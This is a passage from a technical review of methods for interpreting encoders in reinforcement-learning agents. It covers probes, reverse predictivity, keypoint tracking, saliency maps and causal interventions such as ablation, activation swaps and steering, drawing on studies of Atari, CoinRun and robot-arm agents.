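Kutluozen and colleagues object that a variable can be perfectly readable from a representation and still make up a tiny part of it. A better probe would not solve this problem. Suppose an encoder outputs two independent numbers, one that follows the drawer's handle with a variance of 1 and one that follows the gripper with a variance of 9. A probe reads the handle with an $R^2$ of 1, but the handle accounts for only 10% of the output's variance, so it would be odd to call this a "drawer encoder".

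They propose three further measurements:

- *Reverse predictivity* turns the probe round and predicts the representation from the known variables. The score is the share of the representation's variance that they explain, here 0.10 for the handle. Since a single variable could explain at most 90% of this output, the handle reaches 11% of its ceiling.
- *Spectral concentration* takes the few directions in which the representation varies most, as many as there are variables, and measures how far the variables explain them. For the handle the score is 0, because the output varies most with the gripper.
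- *Transfer* fits a probe under one condition and tests it under another, such as a different drawing style.

In their simulation, the ordinary probe gave every network a score of about 1, but reverse predictivity varied. It was only about 0.2 for the untrained network. Networks of the same size (1,024 units) trained to report the two quantities reached 0.78, or 0.99 if the training also penalised large weights.

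They then tested DINOv3, an image encoder trained on unlabelled images, on drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Linear probes predicted the figures' positions with an average $R^2$ of 0.88, against 0.33 for an untrained copy. But the untrained copy's score doubled to 0.66 when they tuned the probe's ridge penalty, so a baseline with an untuned penalty can greatly exaggerate the benefit of training.

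Reverse predictivity separated DINOv3 from the untrained copy more clearly, with scores of 0.18 and 0.02. In one of the two drawing styles, DINOv3 reached 35% of its ceiling on this measure and the untrained copy reached 5%. When the probes were applied to the other style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy.

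DINOv3 therefore does represent positions, but most of its variation reflects other things. Positions were easier to read from its larger versions than from the smallest (0.91 against 0.86), but they took up a smaller share of the variance (0.17 against 0.26). Results on other image sets were less clear. In two of them, training improved the ordinary probe score but lowered reverse predictivity.

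None of the networks in the study chooses actions, but the reverse measure, the share of an encoder's variance that an object explains, suits the question of specialisation better than an ordinary probe does. In a CARE agent, a probe may be able to read the drawer's position from all six encoders even if the drawer explains 60% of the variance in one and 5% in each of the others. The gripper and the handle move together for much of an episode, so their shares overlap, and one should measure how much the handle adds once the gripper is a predictor. An object that explains little variance may still matter, because the policy can put a large weight on a small signal.

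### Two encoders with the same score

A reproduction of LeWorldModel shows that equal probe scores can hide large differences. LeWorldModel is a world model with an image encoder and a second network, the predictor, which learns to predict the next representation from the current ones and the actions taken. In the environment TwoRoom, a dot moves between two rooms joined by a door.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, trained the model with two versions of the data processing. In the first, the predictor mistakenly received only one of the five actions taken between frames. The second corrected this and changed how the images and actions were scaled.

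| Measurement | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Position, linear probe ($R^2$) | 0.9977 | 0.9971 |
| Position, nonlinear probe ($R^2$) | 0.9994 | 0.9994 |
| Actions taken between two frames, linear probe ($R^2$) | 0.929 | 0.913 |
| Effective rank, out of 192 | 18.6 | 67.8 |
| Prediction error on held-out data | 0.3064 | 0.0086 |

The encoders perform about equally well on the probes. But the corrected model's predictor makes errors 36 times smaller than the uncorrected model's, and its encoder spreads its variation over more than three times as many dimensions, as measured by effective rank. Singh guessed that the extra dimensions hold information about actions, but the results of the action probe don't support this, and what they hold is unknown. The comparison uses only one training run for each version.

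Effective rank is also fragile. Recomputing the stored statistics of one normalisation layer, without changing a weight, moved the corrected encoder's rank from 16.5 to 67.8 but barely changed the position probes' results. The probes were not fully reliable either. During training, Singh's quick probes on far fewer frames had shown a gap of about five points between the two encoders, which vanished when both were probed on the same 4,000 frames.

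A probe's score also applies only to the kind of frames it was tested on. For three training runs, Singh evaluated planning in a simplified 32-pixel copy of TwoRoom that looked almost identical to the original. The position probe, tested on original frames, stayed at 0.99 while the planner did worse than random actions. In the encoder's output, the copy's frames were 25 times further from the training data than training frames were from each other. An agent could fail in the same way when it encounters a drawer in a new colour.

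LeWorldModel has also unintentionally produced an encoder that specialised in one object. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained it on scenes with a white ball that bounces by itself and a red ball that the agent has to steer to a target. Across pairs of frames, the distance between the two representations had a correlation of 0.40 with the distance the white ball had moved and −0.0008 with the distance the red ball had moved. Planning failed because it depends on both balls.

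Zhu and colleagues conclude that the encoder leaves out the red ball, but the safer conclusion is that the white ball dominates the representation. Distances are closer to reverse predictivity than to an ordinary probe. If the red ball's position occupied one low-variance direction, it would barely affect the distances, but a probe might still recover it. The white ball's dominance is still a serious defect here, because the planner uses these distances to compare states.

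### Measuring whether an encoder tracks an object

The structure of some encoders makes object specialisation easier to test. A spatial autoencoder compresses an image into a list of keypoints, each a pair of image coordinates, and learns by rebuilding the image from them. Its designers hope each keypoint will mark the position of an object. *Tracking Object Positions in Reinforcement Learning* (Cramer, Reiher and Trimpe, 2023) checks whether this happens.

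A keypoint may follow a corner of a cube instead of its centre, which is just as useful to an agent. They therefore fit a small linear correction, $\hat z_n = A z_n + b$, for keypoint $n$ and add up its squared distances from the true position $x_k$ of object $k$ over an episode:

$$e_{n,k} = \sum_t \lVert \hat z_n^t - x_k^t \rVert^2$$

Each object is matched to the keypoint with the smallest error, and counts as tracked if that error is below a threshold. The tracking capability is the share of objects that are tracked.

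The correction is a probe with only two inputs. Two numbers cannot hold the positions of three objects that move independently, so the problem of every encoder passing every test largely disappears. Some earlier measures lack this advantage because they predicted each object from all keypoints together.

In a simulated task where a robot pushes a cube to a target, KeyNet, the best of the standard designs, averaged a tracking capability of 0.68 over 24 training runs. It tracked the cube and the target well, but it tracked the tip of the robot's arm in only 17% of runs. Three changes, including a penalty on sudden changes in a keypoint's speed, raised the average capability to 0.99 and the share of runs that tracked the arm's tip to 96%. Spatial autoencoders can therefore track objects, but the standard ones do so unreliably, and whether they track a given object may depend on the random seed.

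The paper's most useful result on specialisation comes from two weaker designs with similar overall scores. One tracked the arm but not the target, and the other tracked the target but not the arm. Cramer and colleagues trained agents on the keypoints, with ten runs for each design. When agents received only the keypoints, the design that tracked the arm did better, because an agent has to locate its arm to push anything. When they also received the arm's true position and speed, the design that tracked the target did better. How useful an encoder's specialisation is therefore depends on what other information the agent has.

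The measure starts from the objects, so it does not show whether each keypoint specialises. Several keypoints may follow the cube while others follow nothing. In *Slot Contrastive Networks*, Racah and Chandar (2020) scored both the objects and the parts of the representation. Their network divides its representation into slots, one for each object in an Atari game, and is trained to make the slots differ. They fitted linear probes to all slots together and measured each slot's importance to an object by averaging the absolute values of the probe's weights on that slot. *Compactness* is high if each object depends on few slots, and *modularity* is high if each slot is important for few objects.

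| Encoder | Position $R^2$ | Compactness | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.39 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Slot contrastive network | 0.45 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| CSWM, an earlier method | 0.45 | 0.304 | 0.041 |
| One slot trained on each object's position | 0.84 | 0.266 | 0.198 |

The slot contrastive network encodes some information about objects, but spreads it evenly over the slots, as an untrained network does. Removing the part of the training meant to make the slots differ changed modularity only from 0.0045 to 0.0041. CSWM has the same $R^2$, but its high compactness and low modularity suggest that a few slots encode most of the objects, which would be a form of collapse.

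Each slot in the last row learned the position of a single object, so modularity should be close to 1, but it is 0.198, which casts doubt on the scale. The score is probably low because it is based on the probe's weights. A probe that can draw on all slots spreads its weights across them even when one would be enough, and a slot with small outputs needs large weights to have the same effect. Fitting a separate probe to each encoder avoids both problems.

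### Reading the finished table

The following invented table gives $R^2$ on held-out episodes for an agent with three encoders that receive camera images.

| Source of the prediction | Gripper | Drawer handle | Door handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True position of the gripper | 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Encoder 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Encoder 2 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
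| Encoder 3 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Probes predict the positions of both handles better from encoder 1 than from the untrained encoder, but the improvement is no larger than one would expect from the gripper's position, so there is no sign that encoder 1 represents either handle. Encoder 2 represents the drawer's handle but not the door's, so its content is specialised to the drawer. Encoder 3 has the highest drawer score, but it also represents everything else the probes test for. Since encoder 3 represents the drawer's position too, it might be able to replace encoder 2 if encoder 2 failed.

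When the input is coordinates, the table needs one more test, because a drawer's handle and a puck occupy the same slots of the observation. The test is to fit the probe on drawer episodes and apply it unchanged to puck episodes. If the probe still works, the encoder passes on the position of whatever object is in those slots, and nothing it encodes is specific to drawers. If the probe fails, the encoder treats the two objects differently, but perhaps only because they lie in different places. Episodes in which the puck and the handle occupy similar positions would help to show whether the difference comes from the object or its position.

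A high score also doesn't mean that the information reaches the policy. The policy receives a weighted sum, in which other encoders may drown out or cancel encoder 2's signal. To check, one can fit a probe to the sum, then fit another after removing encoder 2's term. If the score for the drawer's handle drops from 0.92 to 0.70, the policy can get the handle's exact position only through encoder 2. If it stays at 0.92, the other encoders supply the position too. Neither result shows whether the policy uses the position.

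## Seeing where in the image an encoder responds

A probe can show that an encoder's output contains the drawer's position, but not which part of the image the encoder takes it from. For agents that take images as input, researchers investigate this with attribution maps, or saliency maps, which show the parts of an observation that a network's output is most sensitive to. A bright patch on the drawer's handle may suggest a drawer encoder, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the map was made and whether anyone tested the interpretation.

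### How to make a map

The simplest method uses gradients. It computes the derivative $\partial y / \partial x_i$ of an output $y$, such as the value estimate or the score of one action, with respect to each pixel $x_i$. The derivative is large if a tiny change in the pixel would change the output a lot. The resulting maps are quick to compute but hard to read. One reason, according to *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017), is that the tiny changes with the largest effect tend to produce pictures unlike any real game frame.

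Grad-CAM works with larger units than pixels. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids, called channels, each of which records where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. Let $A^k_{uv}$ be the value of channel $k$ at grid position $(u,v)$, and let $w_k$ be the gradient of $y$ with respect to that channel, averaged over all positions. The map is

$$M_{uv} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Big),$$

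enlarged to the size of the picture. A region is bright if it contains patterns that tend to raise $y$. The grid is coarse, so the map may not separate a handle from the gripper that holds it.

Greydanus and colleagues changed the picture itself. They blurred a small patch around position $(i,j)$, gave the blurred frame $I'$ to the agent and measured the change in its action scores $\ell$, the numbers that a softmax turns into action probabilities:

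$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \ell(I) - \ell(I') \rVert^2$$

Blurring a separate copy for each patch, with patches every five pixels in both directions, takes 256 copies of an 80 × 80 frame. A second map uses the change in the value estimate instead.

The formula can be misleading because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Suppose the scores are (2, 1, 0). If blurring one patch changes them to (4, 3, 2), $S$ is 6, although the action probabilities stay the same. If blurring another patch changes them to (1, 2, 0), $S$ is only 1, although the agent now prefers a different action.

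A fourth method builds the map into the encoder as a set of attention weights. The encoder uses a softmax to compute a weight $\alpha_i$ for each position $i$ in the image from the features $z_i$ at that position, and passes on only $\alpha_i z_i$. As with routing weights, a large weight means little if the features it multiplies are close to zero.

Attention maps can also highlight the wrong place. In most convolutional encoders, neighbouring filter windows overlap, so one object shows up at several positions of the small grid. Enlarging the grid then puts bright spots beside the object. The interpretable feature extractor in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) avoids this by using windows that don't overlap. It divides an 84 × 84 frame into a 14 × 14 grid of cells, each computed from its own block of 6 × 6 pixels, and applies attention to that grid. Overlapping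 layers come afterwards, because the agent learns less well without them.

On 57 Atari games, Pham and Cangelosi's agent scored about as well as one with a conventional encoder and attention. In Space Invaders, one of an earlier attention agent's maps placed the enemies too far to the upper left and another placed them too far to the lower left, while the new agent's maps lined up with the enemies. Pham and Cangelosi judged this by eye and did not alter any scenes to test their readings. Their design makes it clearer which pixels got the weight, but how the agent uses those pixels still has to be interpreted.

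These maps usually describe the whole agent. To map encoder 2 of a mixture, one can give encoder 2 the blurred frame and the other encoders the original, keeping the routing weights fixed. The change in $z_2$ shows which parts of the frame the encoder responds to, and the change in the action scores shows which parts affect the agent's choice through this encoder. The two maps can differ because later layers may ignore part of $z_2$. For an agent that reads coordinates, such as CARE, the map consists of one sensitivity value per input number.

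### Early readings of Atari agents

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to explain how strong agents play. Their Pong agent won over 95% of its games. While it positioned its paddle for a shot, the map highlighted almost nothing except the paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that beats its opponent, whose behaviour is fully predictable.

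However, the ball could look unimportant in the map even if the agent was tracking it, because the agent had a memory and the method blurred only the current frame. An agent that had followed the ball through earlier frames could work out its current position without a sharp view of it. Making the ball bounce unpredictably would help to show whether the agent was tracking it, but the paper has no such experiment.

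In one test of the maps, the right answer was known. The researchers added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the frame that indicated what an expert would do. Control agents got random hints. After training, both kinds of agent played at or above human level and in a similar way, but the maps clearly showed that only the agents given expert hints used them. In a survey of 31 students, the share who picked the control agent as the more robust one rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

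The method can therefore find an important region. The experiment is less informative about objects that belong to the game, because the hints had a fixed place and only one possible use, whereas a bright ball could matter for its position, its speed or its presence.

### Object detectors in CoinRun

In 2020, researchers applied attribution to a hidden layer of an agent, then tested their findings by editing the network. The agent played CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which a character runs and jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the agent's value estimate is roughly its estimated chance of finishing the level.

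The researchers asked how much each part of the third of five convolutional layers contributed to this estimate. If $A$ is the layer's output and $F$ is the rest of the network up to the value estimate, the attribution is

$$A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\, d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The formula turns the layer up gradually from zero to its actual output and adds up the effect of each entry along the way. The attributions add up to $F(A) - F(0)$, so they divide the whole estimate, apart from a fixed baseline, among the entries.

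The gradual increase matters because effects can level off. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.5 as a coin signal grows from 0 to half its strength, then stays flat as the signal grows to full strength. The gradient at full strength is zero, so a plain gradient map would miss the coin, but the integral attributes the full 0.5 to it.

The layer has 32 channels, too many to look at one by one in every frame. The researchers therefore collected attributions from a few thousand frames in a table with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each row as a sum of non-negative amounts of a few recurring patterns. Because attributions can be negative, the researchers entered the positive and negative parts as separate rows. Most patterns were close to a single channel.

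The researchers named each pattern by looking at the parts of frames where it was strongest. Some patterns responded to coins, some to saws, and some to enemies moving left. These object detectors had formed without any object labels, but they were imperfect. The coin detector also responded to a white square in the corner of the frame that indicates the character is running right at full speed.

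The maps also helped explain mistakes. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, and the map showed that the jump came from a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that the network had mistaken for a coin.

The researchers tested this interpretation by editing the network. If a pattern detects saws, removing it should make the agent run into saws without affecting its other abilities. They changed the next layer's weights so that it could no longer receive the pattern, then ran each agent on 10,000 levels.

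| Agent | Killed by saw | By enemy moving left | By enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Both predictions held. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the rise in deaths from enemies moving right in the last row.

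When the researchers made the saws invisible, the original agent died from them in 32.20% of levels. Measured against that rate, the edit removed only about 39% of the agent's ability to avoid saws, and further editing could not remove much more than half without damaging other abilities. The pattern does detect saws, but the network must have other ways of detecting them, and the map alone gave no sign of these.

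The sign of an attribution can also be misleading. Saws sometimes got a positive attribution, as if they were beneficial. The researchers suspect that this happens when two objects tend to appear together. For example, coins and long walls both mark the end of a level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 points there, the network can add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimates would be much the same either way, but in the second case the wall would look harmful.

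### Varied levels and readable features

The researchers found interpretable features mainly in the layer that detects objects, and the arrangement of objects is what CoinRun randomises. They therefore proposed a "diversity hypothesis", which says that features tend to be interpretable at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are varied enough at that level. An agent trained on only a few game levels can memorise them and has little need to recognise a coin wherever it appears.

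To test the idea, they varied the number of training levels and trained two agents for each number. Two researchers then independently judged how many of each agent's features they could interpret. The table shows the averages.

| Levels in training | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

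The trend is strong, but the judgements were rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. They consider the hypothesis "highly unproven".

If this also holds for robots, it affects which benchmark to choose. Positions are fixed in the original MT10, so even an agent trained on camera images would gain little from developing a general drawer detector. Varying the positions during training would make the test fairer, and might also create the features the test is meant to find.

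### Turning readings into predictions

Most interpretations of maps were never tested by anything like the editing of the CoinRun agent. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on such maps, in 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly have been tested, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

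"Exploratory Not Explanatory" (Atrey et al., 2020) proposed a fixed form for claims based on saliency maps: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. A claim in this form implies what should happen when somebody changes the scene. The paper tested three claims of its own on agents for Breakout and Amidar, using versions of the games in which the researchers could move objects or change the score. Changing the game in this way keeps the picture realistic, whereas blurring a patch may produce an image unlike any the agent has seen.

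The first claim was that Breakout agents aim at tunnels, the gaps through which the ball can get behind the wall of bricks, a popular view. The tunnel was bright in the map. If the tunnel itself caused this, the bright region should have moved with it when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, but it faded when they shifted them left and grew stronger when they shifted them right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't preserve the pattern either. This is evidence against a general tunnel detector, but the agent might still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them.

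The second claim was that an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, may have used the displayed score as a guide to where to go next, since the score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes lowered the agent's reward, by different amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. Across the three kinds of map, the correlation between the changes in reward and brightness was never above 0.29.

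The map correctly marked the score as relevant, since altering the score did harm the agent's performance. But the map looked nearly the same whether the harm was large or small, so it did not support the specific claim that the agent used the score as a guide.

The third claim was that enemies near the player were brighter on the maps because the agent had learned to watch for close enemies. In ordinary play, maps made by blurring seemed to support this weakly. Brightness fell with distance for all five enemies, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation remained for only one of the five, at −0.13. On the other two kinds of map, moving the enemies had no measurable effect on their brightness. Distance may have been correlated with something else that made enemies bright, such as their place in the maze.

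The experiments supported none of the three readings as stated. Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but can't explain it by themselves. Plausible readings failed often enough in their experiments that such readings need testing, though two games and one learning algorithm are too few to show that most are false.

### Checks on the maps themselves

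A saliency map can also describe the network poorly, even before anyone interprets it. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods that make maps by altering parts of the image, using agents for four games. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A faithful map should change a lot, because the network no longer computes the same thing. Maps made with the method of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer became random, although this layer affects the choice of action most directly. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, largely fixed the problem.

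Huber and colleagues then hid the whole image and uncovered it gradually, starting with the pixels marked most important on the map. If the map is good, the agent's estimate for its original action should recover quickly. The results depended heavily on how the pixels were hidden. In Frostbite, maps made by covering patches in black scored 5.65 when the hidden pixels were black, against 0.51 for a random map. With random noise instead, the same maps scored 0.56, against 0.88 for the random map. No method did well on every version of the test. A map made by blackening patches measures how sensitive the agent is to black patches, which is not quite the same as how important each region is.

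These tests are indirect because nobody knows what actually determines a trained network's output. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, propose testing attribution methods on a system whose workings are completely known. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can pass through, which lets researchers compare an attribution with the actual route from the joystick to the screen. They have shown that such comparisons are feasible, but have not yet shown how well the common methods do. A method that works on a console's logic could still fail on a neural network.

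Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to make better use of existing maps by adding up the attribution over each object's pixels, which reduces a frame to a few numbers. They compare these numbers between agents on the same frames, follow them through training, repeat the analysis with other kinds of map and check whether differences go along with differences in behaviour. Some methods favour large or sharp-edged objects, but when the frames are the same, this bias affects both agents and largely cancels out. The sums differed between learning algorithms, and the differences matched measurable differences in behaviour. But Beylier and colleagues say that the sums alone can't establish whether the policy uses an object.

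Researchers still publish interpretations of saliency maps without testing them. In a student project, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) concluded from Grad-CAM maps that agents rewarded for curiosity attend more broadly than others, but did not change any scenes to check this. The agents had trained on only 10 CoinRun levels, and the diversity hypothesis suggests that agents trained on so few levels would have few interpretable features.

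### When looking at the object is not enough

*Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hung, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses both Grad-CAM maps and linear probes to examine the same encoders. A robot arm has to pick up a square nut and fit it onto a peg, which requires knowing how the nut is turned. The researchers trained encoders in several ways before any reinforcement learning. Linear probes then predicted the nut's angle relative to the gripper in demonstrations not used to train them.

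The map for an encoder trained to imitate the demonstrations was bright on the nut, but its probe reached an $R^2$ of only 0.50, against 0.45 for an untrained encoder. The map for DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, was spread over every object in the scene. Its probe reached 0.60, as did the probe for an encoder trained to place frames from nearby moments close together. The researchers' own method, VRP, trains the encoder to help estimate how good different actions are. Its map was bright on the nut and the place where the gripper touches it, and its probe reached 0.81.

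The imitation encoder's map shows where the encoder responds, but not what it responds to there. The encoder could be responding to the nut's colour or rough position, either of which would make the nut bright without revealing its angle. The maps are less suitable for ranking the encoders, because each explains a different output, such as the predicted action for the imitation encoder and the estimated value of an action for VRP. Some of the differences between the maps may come from this choice of output.

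A high probe score for the angle didn't guarantee a better agent either. After training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the success rate on this task was 93.8% with VRP and 64.2% with an untrained encoder. But the imitation encoder, which had a lower probe score than DINOv2 and the encoder trained on nearby moments, reached 86.7%, compared with 81.3% and 75.4% for those two. With three runs each, the order of these three is uncertain.

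Hung and colleagues also found that some of their value networks hardly used the image at all, which a map of the image cannot show. In one network, trained with SAC, replacing the robot's readings of its own gripper with those from another moment moved the value estimate 90% of the way to that moment's value, while replacing the image representation moved it only 9%. A map for this network would still have a brightest region, and if its colours were scaled to the maximum, as is common, a reader could not tell how little that region affected the value estimate.

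### Using a map properly

A map is most useful for suggesting what to test. Suppose the map for encoder 2 is bright on the drawer's handle in a few frames. The hypothesis, in the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend, would be: the handle is salient, so encoder 2 has learned to locate it, which results in the gripper moving to the handle. Before looking at any more maps, one should write down what this implies:

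- If the cabinet moves 10 cm to the left in the simulator, the bright region moves with it.
- If a puck takes the handle's place, the region becomes much darker. Otherwise the encoder may respond to anything in that spot.
- A probe can read the handle's position from $z_2$ in scenes where the gripper's position doesn't give it away.
- If encoder 2 alone receives a picture with the handle in its old place, the gripper heads for the old place.

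Testing the first two predictions, which concern the map, requires a numerical measure, such as the share of total attribution that falls on the handle, averaged over scenes picked in advance. Computing the same measure for an untrained encoder shows how much of the handle's brightness on the map comes from its size and contrast. Repeating the measurement with a second kind of map helps check whether the result depends on the kind of map used.

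The last prediction is about behaviour, so no map can confirm it. If the bright region follows the handle but the false picture does not affect the gripper's movement, encoder 2 responds to the drawer but does not guide the arm.

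## Testing whether the agent relies on what the encoder contains

Even if a probe can read the drawer's position from encoder 2, the agent may not use that information. Testing this requires changing the encoder's output in a trained agent, without retraining it, and observing what the agent does.

There are four common ways to test this, from the crudest to the most specific: set the encoder's output to zero, replace it with its average, swap in the output from another scene, or shift it along a direction that a probe has found. Zeroing and averaging remove information, so they can only show that the agent performs worse. Researchers can make a more specific prediction, such as that the gripper will reach for a particular wrong place, when they swap or shift the output, because this gives the agent false information.

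### Removing an encoder's output

Zeroing encoder 2 removes the term $a_2 z_2$ from the weighted sum. Under CARE's printed rule, the encoders' outputs also determine the weights, so it matters when an output is zeroed. In the earlier drawer example, encoders 1 and 2 had weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Setting encoder 1's output to zero before the routing step makes both weights 0.5, so encoder 2's contribution grows from a length of 0.24 to 1. The agent's behaviour might then change because of this larger contribution and not because encoder 1 is missing. It is better to compute the weights from the original outputs and zero the encoder only in the sum.

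Zero is also an arbitrary value. Suppose one entry of $a_2 z_2$ averages 5 and the drawer's position never changes it by more than 0.2. Setting the entry to zero changes it by about 5, which is 25 times as much. The later layers then receive an input unlike any in training, and the agent may fail even if it never used the drawer's position.

Replacing the output with its average avoids this jump. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that averaging removes only the information that varies across the data. The choice of data therefore matters. An average over drawer episodes still encodes that the object is a drawer. If the cabinet never moves, as in the original MT10, the average also encodes the cabinet's position, and the agent might open the drawer as well as it did before. An average over all ten tasks removes both facts, but it may be a vector that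 no task produces.

Averaging separately for each time step has another pitfall, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes for language models. At the last position of the longest text, the average is that text's own value, so replacing the value with the average removes nothing. The same problem would occur at the last time step of a robot's longest episode. The paper's own method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that harms the model least, so the damage can't be due to an unlucky choice of constant.

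*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in image classifiers, setting activations to zero did significantly less damage than replacing them with their averages. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the two methods as different doses of the same deletion. It is safest to run both and to distrust a result that appears with only one.

Some papers use "removing" an encoder to mean training the agent without it. *DETACH* (2025) describes an agent with one encoder for its surroundings and one for itself. When the agent was trained without the first, its success rate in new surroundings was 0.64 instead of 0.81. When it was trained without the second, its success rate with new skills was 0.045 instead of 0.127. The CARE agents with only some encoders active were also trained that way. In such cases the rest of the network could learn to do what the missing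 encoder would have done, so the drops don't show what the finished agent relies on.

### Swapping in the output from another scene

For a swap, one records $z_2$ in an episode where the drawer is 10 cm further left and feeds it to the agent in the current scene, leaving everything else unchanged. If the agent takes the drawer's position from encoder 2, the gripper should go 10 cm too far left. As a control, one swaps in $z_2$ from an episode that differs in other ways but has the drawer in the same place, which should change little.

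Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran both versions on an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. About halfway through its network, 11 of 128 channels seemed to mark where the cheese was. The researchers replaced these channels' activity with activity from another maze and checked whether the agent's preferred move changed at the square where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the cheese's location. Because the move sometimes changed even when the location was the same, either the channels also carry other information or any swap causes some disruption.

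A swap can also show what kind of information the agent uses. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. One of them, π0.5, has a vision-language backbone and a separate network, the action expert, that produces movements. The researchers recorded the activity of two layers of the action expert during one task and wrote it into the same layers during another. Excluding near-ties, the robot's actions resembled those of the first task more closely than those of the second in 99.6% of cases. It completed the second task in only 2.6% of episodes. A random change of the same size left the resemblance at chance level.

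On a physical arm, the same kind of swap made the robot perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks and 18 of 26 for the reverse pair. Random changes did so in 1 of 48 trials. The researchers then moved the object from the recorded task by 10–15 cm. With the swap, the robot reached for the old position in all 50 trials, even when nothing was there. Without it, the robot went to the object. The swapped activity specified a location and contained nothing that would let the robot find the object after it moved. A "drawer encoder" that had only learned where the cabinet stands would behave the same way.

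The swapped output comes from a real scene, but it may never occur naturally alongside the other encoders' outputs. For example, encoder 1 might represent a gripper closed around the handle while the swapped $z_2$ represents a handle 10 cm away. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal state outside its natural range. This is harmless when the later layers treat the new state like a natural one, but it can also trigger behaviour that isn't evidence of how the network normally works.

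### Shifting a direction found by a probe

A swap replaces everything in $z_2$, including the gripper's position and anything else that differed between the scenes. A probe makes a narrower change possible. If the probe predicts the drawer's position as $w \cdot z_2 + b$, then

$$z_2' = z_2 + \delta\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

changes its prediction by exactly $\delta$. With $w = (2, 1)$ and a shift of 0.10 m, one adds (0.04, 0.02) to the output, and the prediction rises by 2 × 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.10. If the agent uses this direction as the drawer's position, the gripper should move by about 10 cm.

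If the gripper does not move, the probe may have found a direction that the policy ignores. In a mixture, the shift is also multiplied by encoder 2's weight before it reaches the policy, so a small weight would shrink it, and the other encoders may still supply the true position. Shifting all the encoders that carry the position, each along its own probe's direction, can tell these cases apart.

Shifting activations along a direction can change the agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't normally rely on that direction. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that such edits can act through a dormant pathway, a route through the network that has no effect in normal operation. Researchers disagree about how common this is. Removing the direction helps check for it, because removing something dormant should not make the agent perform worse.

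### When other parts fill the gap

Removal can also make an important encoder look useless. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer's effect grew and partly compensated for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) concludes that this makes removal an unreliable measure of a part's role. If the rest of the network compensates perfectly, it is unclear whether to call the part irrelevant or important.

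CARE's encoders run in parallel, so while the weights stay fixed, no encoder can respond to the removal of another within the same step. But another encoder may already have been supplying the drawer's position, and removing encoders in pairs can reveal this. If removing encoder 2 lowers drawer success by 3 points, removing encoder 5 lowers it by 2 and removing both lowers it by 80, either encoder can largely make up for the loss of the other. An agent with six encoders has only 15 pairs to test.

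The agent can also recover over time. A gripper that misses the handle gets a new observation at the next step and can try again. But small errors can add up until the agent fails. It therefore helps to measure both how much the removal changes the action on the same observation and how much it changes the success rate over whole episodes.

### A test of selectivity

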